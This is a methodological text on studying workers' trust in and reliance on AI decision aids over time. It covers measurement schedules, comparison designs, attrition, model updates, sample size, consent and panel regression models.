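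Asking workers for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice may add less work if that judgement also helps decide the case. Berger and colleagues propose that the worker and the AI decide independently, and that a second person settles the case if they disagree. They simulated this by combining existing answers. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which many workplaces couldn't afford.

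### When the worker and the aid share information

A second opinion adds less when it is based on the same evidence as the first. Suppose half of a clinic's scans show cancer, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of cancer in one scan at 80%, or odds of four to one. If they used entirely separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to one, a 94% chance. If the AI used only what the radiologist had already seen, the chance is still 80%.

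Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, take this overlap into account when they estimate trust. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. With an overlap of one half and an equally capable worker and AI, the right answer in the example is 86%. Their model of how people decide is a weighted sum:

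score = (own weight × own evidence) + (AI weight × AI's evidence).

Each piece of evidence is expressed as the logarithm of the odds, and the worker answers yes if the score is above zero. A worker may give the AI a low weight because they already know much of its evidence, which is sensible, or because they discount it further, which Kong and colleagues call undertrust. They describe this further discount with a number that equals 1 when there is no discount. They infer the discount from workers' decisions, so it is closer to what this literature usually calls reliance than to an attitude.

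These reasons are hard to tell apart with only one AI, so Kong and colleagues compare similar workers who use two AIs with different amounts of overlap. Workers would be expected to weight the two AIs differently if they recognise the overlap, and equally if they ignore it. For each AI, the method requires the worker's unaided judgement and confidence, the AI's probability, the aided decision and the ground truth.

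They applied the method to ChatBench, a study in which people recruited online answered questions on mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 answers they analysed, from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI. They estimated trust at 0.285, which suggests people gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight they should have.

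That figure probably exaggerates how unreasonable they were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, but participants saw only one response. In about 62% of cases, the AI had been right every time or wrong every time, which no participant could have known. The estimate also varied from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers capped these extreme values.

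A simulation by Kong and colleagues supports this doubt. When a participant and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the participant's choice with that of a rule based on the participant's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised overall accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The participants could read the AI's reasoning, which may have given them useful information beyond its record.

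The model also suggests that some undertrust can protect a worker who counts the same evidence twice, although it would be better to recognise the overlap. For example, a worker might already have 90% of the AI's evidence but treat it all as new. If this worker gives the AI full weight, any AI with less than 80% of the worker's own capability will make their decisions worse. At half weight, the threshold falls to 60%.

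In a study over time, overlap can change. If radiologists gradually come to look where the software points, they will agree with it more often even if they give its output no extra weight. Measuring overlap at intervals could reveal this, but the existing estimates are rough. Kong and colleagues' two methods gave similar values for trust (0.285 and 0.254) but very different values for GPT-4o's overlap with the participants (0.48 and 0.07). Which of the two AIs overlapped more also depended on the method, so a modest change over six months would be very hard to detect.

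## Choosing the schedule, comparison and sample

A longitudinal study measures the same workers repeatedly. Its organisers have to decide when to measure, what to compare and how many workers to recruit, mostly before they have any data, and they can't fix some mistakes later. For example, if nobody recorded how well the workers did without the AI aid, no analysis can recover that information.

### When to measure

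Researchers should measure two or three months of ordinary work before the aid is introduced, to learn how accurate each worker is without it and whether that accuracy is already rising or falling. A single month is risky because of regression to the mean. Just before the launch, researchers should also ask each worker how many of the aid's first 100 outputs they expect to be right. Without those estimates, researchers who find well-placed trust in the third month of use won't know whether the workers learned it or started with it.

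Trust probably changes fastest at the start. In the Beta model described earlier, the first success raised trust about seven times as much as the tenth. A study that first surveys workers after a month could miss most of the change. Researchers could ask the three short trust questions every working day for four weeks and once a week after that, and give the full scale once a month. Over six months, this would take about half as much of each worker's time as asking the short questions every day.

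Surveys also need to be frequent around errors and updates. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, few of which measured what people did after the AI made a mistake. In one that deliberately introduced errors, trust ratings fell more than reliance did. Six studies from a single database can't show how common this difference is, but a study that measures both trust and reliance in the days after an error could detect it.

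Surveys that follow errors can distort the measure of average trust, however. Suppose a worker's trust is 5.5 on ordinary days and 4.5 on the day after an error, and errors come once in ten working days. The true average is 5.4. If researchers survey the worker on one ordinary day a week and again after each error, the average of the answers is about 5.2. An unexpected survey may also alert the worker that something went wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by also sending extra surveys in some randomly chosen ordinary weeks, and by calculating average trust only from the regular surveys.

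The study's length should depend mainly on how often workers meet an error. Someone who handles 20 cases a day with an aid that is wrong once in 200 cases will meet an error about once every ten working days. In a four-week study, the average worker would meet two errors, and about 13% of workers would meet none. If workers noticed only half of the errors, about 37% would notice none and would answer questions about an aid that seemed perfect to them.

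| How often the aid is wrong | Average time between errors, at 20 cases a day | Time to meet ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 20 | 1 working day | 2 weeks |
| 1 case in 200 | 10 working days | About 5 months |
| 1 case in 2,000 | 100 working days | About 4 years |

Ten errors per worker is an arbitrary target, but two or three are hardly enough to distinguish a worker's habits from luck. Few researchers can wait four years, so studies of very reliable aids have to combine errors from many workers or plant test cases.

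Habits can also take a long time to settle. In the embolism study, radiologists' average rejection rate did not level off until the second year. A six-month study there would probably have ended while the rate was still falling.

### What to compare

A change over time could come from experience with the aid or from something else that happened in the same months. Different designs rule out different alternatives, and they ask different things of an employer:

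| Design | What it rules out | Main remaining problem | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised features | Differences between the workers who get each version | Workers tell each other what they have seen | Let chance decide who gets which version |
| Staggered introduction | Updates, seasons and other events that affect everyone at once | Late starters hear about the aid before they get it | Make some teams wait, ideally in random order |
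| Cutoff in a score | Differences between cases that do and don't get a recommendation | The result applies only near the cutoff | Keep the scores and leave the cutoff alone |
| Before-and-after | Stable differences between workers, if the same people take part | Anything else that changed at the same time | Delay the launch long enough to record unaided work |
| Tenure curve | Changes to the aid, if all the data come from the same month | Some users leave, and early adopters differ from late ones | Share its usage logs |

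Researchers can test a feature of an AI aid by randomly assigning who gets it. If a randomly chosen half of a company's teams see the aid's confidence beside each answer, a later difference between the two halves comes from the display or from luck. To learn how the display's effect changes with experience, researchers also need to check whether the difference grows or shrinks over the months.

Researchers can randomise by case, as the Alibaba study did with its packing orders, or by worker. Randomising by case gives more data about immediate effects. But a worker who sees confidence scores in half of the cases will apply what they learn to the other half. A study of slow changes should therefore keep each worker on the same version throughout. If workers sit together and compare notes, randomising whole teams is safer.

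Staggered introduction is the best match for the question of whether use itself changes trust or reliance, because it lets researchers compare new and experienced users in the same month. Suppose workers reject 30% of an aid's alerts in January and 12% in April, but the developer updated the software on 1 April. A second group that starts in April can show which explanation is right:

| Cause of the fall | First group, January | First group, April | Second group, April | Second group, July |
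|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of use | 30% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| The April update | 30% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the second group starts at 12%, the update is more likely to be the cause, though these workers may also have heard from colleagues that the alerts are usually right. Asking them before they start what they expect would help to check this. The groups may also differ in enthusiasm, because managers often give a new tool to enthusiasts first.

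A cutoff in a score can provide a comparison without an experiment, as it did in Virginia's courts. This works only if nobody can adjust the score to get the recommendation they want. If a probation officer can leave out a point to help a sympathetic defendant, the people just below the cutoff will differ from those just above it. To find out whether the recommendation's influence fades, a researcher also needs many cases near the cutoff in every period.

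Before-and-after comparisons are easier to arrange but harder to interpret, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed. They are much more useful with a similar team that never gets the aid. Suppose the team with the aid sees its unaided accuracy fall from 80% to 74%, while the other team's falls from 81% to 78%. Half of the six-point fall then seems to come from something that affected both teams, such as harder cases. This assumes that both teams' accuracy would have changed by the same amount without the aid, which is more believable if it rose and fell together for several months before the launch.

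Tenure curves plot behaviour against length of use, often for different people at each point. Companies can produce them from logs they already have, so they are common in research on software. They can suggest what to study, but a curve can rise steeply even when no one's behaviour has changed.

### People who leave

Take 100 people who use a coding agent. Half of them let it run without approving each action in 5% of their sessions, and the other half do so in 35%, so the average is 20%. Over the next few months, 45 of the cautious users give up on the agent. The average among the 55 who remain is

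(5 × 5% + 50 × 35%) / 55 = 32%.

Attrition, the loss of participants or users, could make a chart of automatic approval against experience rise from 20% to 32% even if no user's behaviour changed.

One remedy is to use a fixed cohort, meaning the same people at every point. The 55 who stayed also averaged 32% at the start, so the apparent rise disappears. Researchers should also report how much each person changed (here, zero for everyone), because changes in opposite directions can cancel out even in a fixed cohort's average.

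A fixed cohort still includes only the people who stayed. If the 45 users left because the agent had deleted their files, the results would miss the study's most important loss of trust. Researchers therefore need to keep following people who stop using the aid. This is easier at work than among the general public, because people who abandon an aid usually stay in the same job. They can still answer surveys, and their decisions still appear in the employer's records. Average reliance should include these workers, at 0%.

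It helps to record whether people left the job, stopped using the aid or only stopped answering the surveys, and to ask those who stopped using the aid why. A switch to a competitor's product may be much stronger evidence about the aid than retirement is. New arrivals should have their own starting dates and separate results. In the study by Hümmer and colleagues, people both joined and left, so the averages for the three surveys describe partly different groups.

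When researchers can't reach workers who left, they can calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. Suppose 80 of 100 workers complete the last survey and their average trust is 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average for all 100 would be 4.2 if the other 20 had all answered 1, and 5.4 if they had all answered 7. These extremes are unlikely, but a claim that trust rose from 4.8 to 5.0 depends on how the missing workers would have answered.

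### When the aid changes

An update can change where an AI aid fails, so a worker who has learned its old weaknesses may trust it in the wrong cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients.

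They tested the idea with a game in which people recruited online judged whether boxes were defective. For each of 150 boxes, a player could accept the AI's answer, gaining four cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer but earn nothing. The AI was 80% accurate at first and made its errors on boxes with particular features, such as blue squares, so players could learn when to decline its answer. After 75 boxes, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did worse than they would have done without the update when it introduced errors on boxes that the AI had previously got right, and better when it introduced no new errors.

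The payments made this result more likely. A player who knew exactly when the AI failed would have averaged 3.2 cents per box before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 boxes, but accepting one new error cost 16 cents. In a job where mistakes do little harm or the update brings a larger improvement, the gain could easily outweigh the losses during relearning. The players' results stabilised again after the disruption, so a study needs frequent measurements around an update to see both the setback and the recovery.

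Recent language models make new errors of this kind. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query with grades from successive models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7% of all its grades were wrong where the older model's had been right.

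Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much worse. With one set of instructions, 28% of grades went from correct to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as 28% of the older model's correct grades, but it must be 28% of all grades, because losing 28% of the correct ones would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell by 20 to 22 points, from between 56% and 60%. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades the older one had got right. With different instructions, the same change of model raised accuracy. A developer's announcement that a model has improved is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular product.

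Researchers should run each version on a fixed set of cases with known answers, using the same product and settings as the workers. Suppose the old version gets 450 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 460. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call the new errors "negative flips" and measure them as a share of the cases the old version got right, here 20 out of 450, or 4.4%. Some models also give different answers to the same question on different days, so it is worth running each version several times to see how many answers change without an update.

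Testing a broad set of cases takes more work than testing only those most likely to change, but it is safer. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that could identify the cases most likely to change, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities. Some signs helped with some tasks, but none worked best across all the tasks and updates. They also studied small models whose internal workings they could inspect, and most workplace researchers won't have that access.

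Workers can't be relied on to report when an aid changes. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people used face recognition to search for matches to photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each randomly assigned to an old or a new model. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20. Yet people said the model had changed in 57% of the comparisons where it had and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Each search usually involved a different photograph, which made changes harder to notice, and people with months of experience might do better.

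Those participants still rated the new model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. An unnoticed update could therefore raise trust ratings, and the rise could be mistaken for an effect of experience. Performance improved much less. People found 63% of true matches, up from 56%, and were about as likely as before to accept a wrong match.

Announcing an update may also change trust. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a software agent in a simple game and then judge whether its next version was better. People tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged more accurately after watching the two versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most. Workers may be less hopeful about an update they had no part in, but researchers should still record the announcement date separately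 from the update date.

Updates can be frequent. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" began to point to a different version of the company's chat model on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A six-month study that used this name would have covered several versions of the model. Recording a more specific name helps, but a model can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September, OpenAI corrected a fault that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, without changing their names. Researchers should therefore rerun the fixed cases every month as well as after each announced update.

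Some developers let customers stay on a dated version, but not indefinitely. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. A researcher who plans to use the same version for a year therefore risks losing it before the study ends. Freezing the aid also means that workers miss improvements and that the results describe an aid others may no longer use.

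If the aid has to change during the study, researchers can build the update into the design. Half of the teams, chosen at random, could switch in March and the rest in April, with everyone answering daily trust questions in both months. The log should record which version was used for each case, especially where workers can choose. When Mohanty and colleagues let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch between the old and new models, the users preferred the new one for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19.

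### How many workers

Workplace logs can contain thousands of decisions by very few people. Decisions by the same worker resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than a decision by someone new. The intraclass correlation, which earlier described how alike the members of a team are, can also describe how alike one worker's decisions are. For estimating an average, such as the overall agreement rate,

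equivalent independent cases = total cases / [1 + (cases per worker − 1) × intraclass correlation].

With 20 workers, 200 cases each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the 4,000 decisions carry about as much information as 365 independent ones. If the agreement rate is 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, when a calculation that ignored the clustering would give about one. Recruiting more workers helps far more than collecting more cases from the same ones:

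| Sample | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, 200 cases each | 4,000 | 365 |
| 20 workers, 400 cases each | 8,000 | 382 |
| 40 workers, 200 cases each | 8,000 | 731 |

With 20 workers, the figure can never exceed 400, however many cases each one handles.

For questions about differences between workers, such as whether novices rely on the aid more than experts, the sample is just 20 people. A comparison of ten novices with ten experts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability, a study would need about 64 people in each group. If the researchers randomise whole clinics, the number of clinics matters most. Comparing one hospital that has the aid with one that doesn't can't separate the aid's effect from other differences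 between the hospitals, even with hundreds of doctors in each.

Measuring the same workers twice removes stable differences between them from the comparison, but workers may change by different amounts. If their true changes have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average change among 20 workers has a margin of error of nearly five points, however many cases each worker completes.

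The aid's errors are usually the scarcest data. If the aid is wrong once in 200 cases, those 4,000 decisions contain only about 20 wrong outputs, or one per worker. An estimate of how often workers follow wrong advice would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If 40 workers each handled 20 cases a day for 125 working days, they would see about 500 errors, and the margin would be between five and six points after allowing for clustering at the same intraclass correlation. Researchers should plan the sample around the number of errors they need, then add enough workers to allow for dropouts. To finish with 60 workers after losing a quarter, they must start with 80.

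### Consent, managers and compulsory use

An employer's decision to have its staff use an aid doesn't give researchers permission to study them. Workers may find it hard to refuse a request from their manager, so the researchers should send the invitations themselves and keep managers from learning who declined. Declining should not affect a worker's access to the aid. Since people who dislike monitoring may also be wary of AI, the study should report how many declined.

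Randomising who gets an aid also affects patients, customers or defendants who never agreed to take part, and an ethics committee should consider their interests. Making half of a hospital's wards wait a year is hard to justify if there is already good evidence that the aid saves lives. But if the hospital can train only two wards a month anyway, choosing their order at random does little harm.

As with planted test cases, managers should receive only group results. Results for small groups can still identify people, because a table of override rates by department, sex and seniority may contain a row for the only senior woman in a department. A written agreement can set a minimum group size, such as ten, and keep survey answers and test results off the employer's systems. Researchers shouldn't promise complete secrecy. They should tell workers that the employer may already hold the usage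 logs, and explain what they will do if the data suggest that someone is repeatedly missing tumours.

Without these protections, a worker who thinks a low override rate looks good may follow advice they doubt and report more trust than they feel.

Compulsory use makes reliance an even poorer sign of trust. Suppose workers must follow an aid unless they complete a form that takes five minutes. Someone who doubts three outputs a day would need 15 minutes for the forms, and may complete one only for the most serious doubt. The agreement rate would then partly measure how much people dislike the form. If the company abolished it, agreement might fall immediately without any loss of trust. Researchers should record when such rules start and end, as they do with software updates. They can also ask workers to make some judgements before the advice appears, and to say how many outputs they expect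 to be right.

Purely voluntary use has the opposite problem, because most of the records come from people who already like the aid. If the employer agrees, a good research design is to show every worker the aid's output but let them reject it without extra paperwork. This keeps sceptics in the data, and their decisions better reflect what they think of the advice.

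## Analysing change over time

The main question is whether workers' decisions to follow the aid became more closely tied to the aid being right. Trends in trust or agreement can't show this. Raees and Papangelis found that most research scores reliance one interaction at a time and rarely examines how reliance changes over time.

### The core model

Logistic regression is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a worker followed the aid. It works with the logarithm of the odds. In year one of the 1,000-alert example, the worker accepted 670 true alerts and rejected 190, so the odds of following right advice were 670/190, or about 3.5, and the log odds were about 1.3. Log odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean less than 50%. The model is

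log odds of following = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × right + b₃ × (time × right).

Here, "right" is 1 when the aid is right and 0 when it is wrong, and "time" is 0 in year one and 1 in year two. The example gives these coefficients:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Learning | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log odds of following wrong advice in year one | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| b₁ | Change in those log odds by year two | 0 | +2.1 |
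| b₂ | Gap between right and wrong advice in year one | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| b₃ | Change in that gap by year two | +3.2 | −1.0 |

The gap is called a log odds ratio. It starts at about 2.6 and becomes 5.7 if the worker learns or 1.6 if the worker defers, so b₃ is about +3.2 or −1.0 (calculated before rounding). A positive b₃ means that following became more closely tied to the aid being right. Without the product term, researchers would find that following increased in both cases, so they couldn't tell learning from deference.

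A b₃ close to zero is easy to misread. If the worker's d′ stayed the same and only their readiness to accept alerts grew, b₃ would be about +0.2, because logistic regression uses a slightly different curve from d′. Probit regression uses the same curve as d′, so its b₃ is the change in d′. If the two methods disagree about the direction of a small change, the data don't support a claim of learning or deference.

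With 1,000 alerts a year, the 95% confidence interval for the deferring worker's b₃ runs from about −1.6 to −0.4. With 100 alerts a year, it would run from about −2.9 to +0.9, so the study could easily miss the change.

When a study has many workers, a multilevel model gives each worker their own coefficients, which vary around an average. Some workers accept more advice from the start (a different intercept), and some change faster than others (a different slope). Letting all four coefficients vary adds ten quantities to estimate: four variances and six correlations. With 20 workers, researchers will probably have to simplify the model, but they should try to keep the variation in b₃. If they assume that everyone changed by the same amount, they will be too confident about the average change.

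Researchers should also convert the results back into percentages. Suppose half the workers have log odds of 3 (a 95% chance of following the advice) and half have −1 (27%). The average log odds are 1, which corresponds to 73%, but the workers follow 61% of the advice on average.

The radiologists' rejection rate fell quickly and then levelled off. A model with a separate coefficient for each quarter would show such a pattern better than one that fits a straight line over time.

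### Harder cases and uncertain answers

When an aid improves, its users can look worse at judging its advice. Suppose workers follow 10% of wrong outputs when the error is obvious and 60% when it is subtle. In January, 80% of the aid's errors are obvious. By June, the developer has fixed many of the obvious errors, and they make up only 30% of those that remain. The rate of following wrong advice rises from 20% to 45%, although workers respond to each kind of error as they did before. If they follow 90% of right advice throughout, b₃ is about −1.2, which looks worse than the deference in the example.

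Researchers can separate the two by adding each case's difficulty to the model, along with the product of difficulty and "right". When several workers judge the same cases, researchers can also give each case its own intercept. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) gave each task its own intercept when it modelled whether people chose to use AI.

Researchers should use a measure of case difficulty that does not depend on the workers in the study, such as how often other people get the case right without the aid. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that clinicians trusted the AI less when a case seemed harder, and also when the AI was wrong, even before they learned whether it was right. But months of use can change how hard a case seems. If experience makes cases feel easier and so raises trust, adjusting for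 perceived difficulty would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Even a low rate of mistakes in the ground truth can also noticeably change the estimate of b₃. If an expert panel mislabels a random 5% of outputs in the 1,000-alert example, it will label about 176 outputs as wrong, including 43 that are right. The estimate then shrinks from +3.2 to about +2.5 under learning, and from −1.0 to about −0.6 under deference. Researchers can have a second panel judge a sample of the cases to estimate roughly how often the labels are wrong, then recalculate b₃ for a plausible range of error rates. If the panel makes more mistakes in one year than in the other, or tends to side with the aid, the bias can go in either direction.

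### Change within workers and differences between them

Two workers rate their trust in the same aid in two different weeks:

| Worker | Trust in week one | Advice followed | Trust in week two | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 90% | 7 | 90% |

Across the four worker-weeks, trust in the aid and the amount of advice followed have a correlation of 0.95. But neither worker followed more advice in the week when they trusted the aid more. The correlation is high because B both trusts the aid more than A and follows it more. This difference between workers doesn't show what happens when one worker's trust rises.

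This problem affects an otherwise careful experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Participants solved 30 problems each. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When they disagreed with the AI on the next problem, they were more likely to switch to its answer if their last rating was high. The correlations between trust and switching were between 0.80 and 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

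The ratings came before the decisions, which is a strength. But Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, so the high ratings may have come largely from different doctors than the low ones. They also calculated the correlations from the average at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. The correlations therefore don't show how well trust predicts a single decision.

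The solution is to split each trust rating into the worker's average and the deviation from it, and enter both in the model. In the table, A's average is 3.5 and the deviations are −0.5 and +0.5. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, did this and found that trust was still clearly related to reliance within the same person, with a coefficient of 0.53.

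An average can also hide groups that move in opposite directions. If half of the workers in the 1,000-alert example learn and half defer, the average b₃ is about +1.1, which alone would suggest that the workforce is learning. The multilevel model would show a wide spread, but it normally assumes a bell curve. A bell curve with this average and spread would put about 30% of workers below zero, although half got worse. Researchers should therefore plot each worker's change as well. For workers who saw few errors, the model pulls the estimate towards the average, which reduces the risk of mistaking luck for a change but can also hide a real one.

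An average curve can look like a series of stages even if few individuals went through them. Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times over 18 months. Their average trust in generative AI fell, stayed low and then rose above its starting level. Zhang warns that these are only four averages and that the study did not test for distinct stages. Researchers would need each student's own curve to tell whether many students followed this path or whether one group lost trust early and another gained it late.

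### A drop and a recovery

A straight line through six months of ratings would miss most of what happens after an error. A simple model of the days that follow is

trust = usual level − lasting loss − temporary loss × 0.5^(days since the error / half-life).

Suppose the lasting loss is 0.2 points, the temporary loss is 0.8 and the half-life is three days. Trust falls by one point on the day of the error. It is 0.6 points below its usual level after three days, about 0.4 after a week and 0.2 after a month. A survey a week after the error would register just over a third of the initial drop.

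The model should count time from errors the worker could have noticed. If workers notice only half of the errors and the researchers include them all, the average drop in trust will look half as large as it is. Aids also tend to make more errors on difficult cases, and difficulty may itself lower trust, so researchers should compare these errors with equally difficult cases that the aid got right. Researchers can test whether a good record makes the drop smaller, as the idea of relationship equity predicts, by letting the size of the drop depend on how long the worker has used the aid.

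### Does trust drive reliance, or the reverse?

Workers may follow an aid more because they trust it more, or may come to trust it because they have followed it without trouble. Showing that early trust predicts later behaviour doesn't establish which explanation is right. Zhang reports that students' trust at the start predicted their intention to keep using AI 18 months later, with a coefficient of 0.40. But students who trusted AI at the start probably already intended to keep using it. If trust and intention correlated at 0.7 at the start, and early intention correlated at 0.6 with late intention, early trust would correlate at about 0.42 with late intention even if it had no effect of its own. Zhang measured intention at the start but did not adjust for it, and acknowledges that the result is not an effect of trust on change in intention.

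The cross-lagged panel model makes that adjustment in both directions:

trust this month = a × trust last month + b × reliance last month + error

reliance this month = c × reliance last month + d × trust last month + error.

If d is above zero, workers with higher trust last month rely on the aid more this month than their earlier reliance would predict. The coefficient b measures the reverse relation, between last month's reliance and this month's trust, given earlier trust. This model was long the standard choice. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for such two-way relations were of this type.

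Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can mislead when people differ in stable ways. Suppose that 60% of the variation in both trust and reliance comes from fixed differences between workers, these fixed parts have a correlation of 0.8, and everything else is independent noise, so neither trust nor reliance ever changes the other. The model would still give b and d values of about 0.25, because last month's trust contains information about a worker's usual reliance that one noisy month of reliance doesn't capture.

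In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* (2025), Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues applied a cross-lagged panel model to three surveys of American employees. They concluded that calculative trust leads to cognitive trust and then to affective trust, and that effects also run in the opposite direction. Unless the analysis separated out stable differences between employees, we would expect the same two-way links if some employees were simply more trusting in every respect.

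The alternative that Hamaker and colleagues propose is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each measurement into three parts:

trust = everyone's average that month + the worker's stable difference + that month's deviation.

The model divides reliance in the same way and then applies the two lagged equations only to the deviations. The coefficient d now describes whether a worker who trusts the aid more than usual in March relies on it more than usual in April. In the example with fixed differences and noise, d would be zero. The choice of model can also change the results substantially with real data. When Usami applied both models to six surveys of 4,671 adolescents about smoking in films and their own smoking, the lagged coefficients differed in size, statistical significance and even sign.

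The newer model needs at least three rounds of measurement, but 39% of the studies in the review had only two. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes concerns that the model is unstable in small samples with fewer than four rounds. The basic version also has no separate term for measurement error. According to Usami, a related model that includes this term needs at least four rounds, and perhaps ten for stable results.

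The interval between rounds also matters. If half of any change in trust fades each day, only 3% remains after five days, and monthly surveys will show no effect of trust on reliance even if the day-to-day effect is strong.

Lüdtke and Robitzsch argue, according to Usami, that the model deals properly with unmeasured stable causes only under quite limited conditions. It assumes that a worker's stable difference adds the same amount every month and is unrelated to the monthly deviations. That fits a worker who always gives high ratings, but not one whose curiosity leads them to learn a little more about the aid each month, so that the effect of curiosity builds up. The dynamic panel model, which is common in economics, allows for this accumulation.

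*A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) addresses the further problem that the stable part may not be real. For example, trust that drifts slowly over several years could look like a fixed trait in a six-month study.

Some researchers also defend the older model because many theories concern lasting differences, which the newer model sets aside (Hamaker, 2023, *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*). This is a fair point about what to study, but the older model mixes the two kinds of difference and so measures neither cleanly. The newer model or the dynamic panel model is better for testing whether a change in a worker's trust alters that worker's reliance. Usami recommends choosing a model according to how the data probably arose and then checking whether the others give similar results.

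None of these models removes the influence of something unmeasured that changes over time. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of a party that makes someone both talkative and happy. At work, a software update could immediately make workers follow the aid more often, because its answers now match their own, and raise their trust ratings over the next month. Reliance would then seem to increase trust, although the update caused both. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* describes how a shared influence that persists from one round to the next can produce statistically significant but spurious effects even in the random-intercept model. Researchers should therefore include the aid's recent accuracy, its version and the worker's workload in their models.

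Even that can go wrong, because reliance affects some of these influences. For example, workers who rely heavily on the aid notice fewer of its errors, which affects their trust. In *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*, Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compare the usual models with an approach that weights observations. An observation gets more weight when the worker's trust was unlikely given their recorded history, so trust is no longer associated with that history in the weighted data. Weighting requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationships, but researchers must still have recorded the important influences.

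An experiment avoids much of this, but researchers can't assign trust at random. They can, for example, randomly assign when workers see a planted error, then measure trust and reliance. If both fall, the error caused the drop, but reliance may have fallen because workers learned to recognise that type of error rather than because they trusted the aid less.

### Missing answers

*Missing Pieces*, a study of gig drivers, coded a driver as not relying on the scheduling tool if the driver wanted to use it less the next day, wanted to pause it, or didn't complete the next day's survey. Some drivers who skip a survey have probably given up on the tool, but others are just busy. Suppose the share of drivers who answer falls from 95% to 80%, while the share of those who want to keep using the tool stays at 90%. Reliance coded this way would fall from 86% to 72% even if no driver had changed their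 mind. A study should report its results both with and without counting missed surveys as non-reliance.

Excluding everyone with missing responses is rarely better. Of the 600 students who received the first questionnaire, Zhang kept only the 524 who completed all four surveys, so the curve describes people who were willing to keep answering questions about AI.

Two common methods use the incomplete records as well. Full-information maximum likelihood fits the model to whatever answers each person gave. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. Both normally assume that the recorded data can explain who is missing. The two methods can give different results. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* used a random-intercept model to test whether depression in one spouse predicted later depression in the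 other. For American couples, there was no clear effect in either direction with full-information maximum likelihood, but the effects in both directions were significant with multiple imputation.

Neither method solves the problem if workers skip a survey because their trust has just collapsed. Researchers can still report how low the missing answers would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the earlier example of a rise from 4.8 to 5.0 with 20 of 100 workers missing, the rise would disappear if those 20 averaged 4.0. Readers can then judge whether an average that low is likely.

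### What to register beforehand

Three definitions of following, two ways of measuring time, two rules for excluding workers and two treatments of missing answers allow 24 analyses. If nothing had changed and the analyses were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. *Missing Pieces* has a common form of this problem. It started with all the relevant variables and removed some by hand until a measure of fit was at its best. This is reasonable for exploring data, but it makes the remaining effects look more certain than they are.

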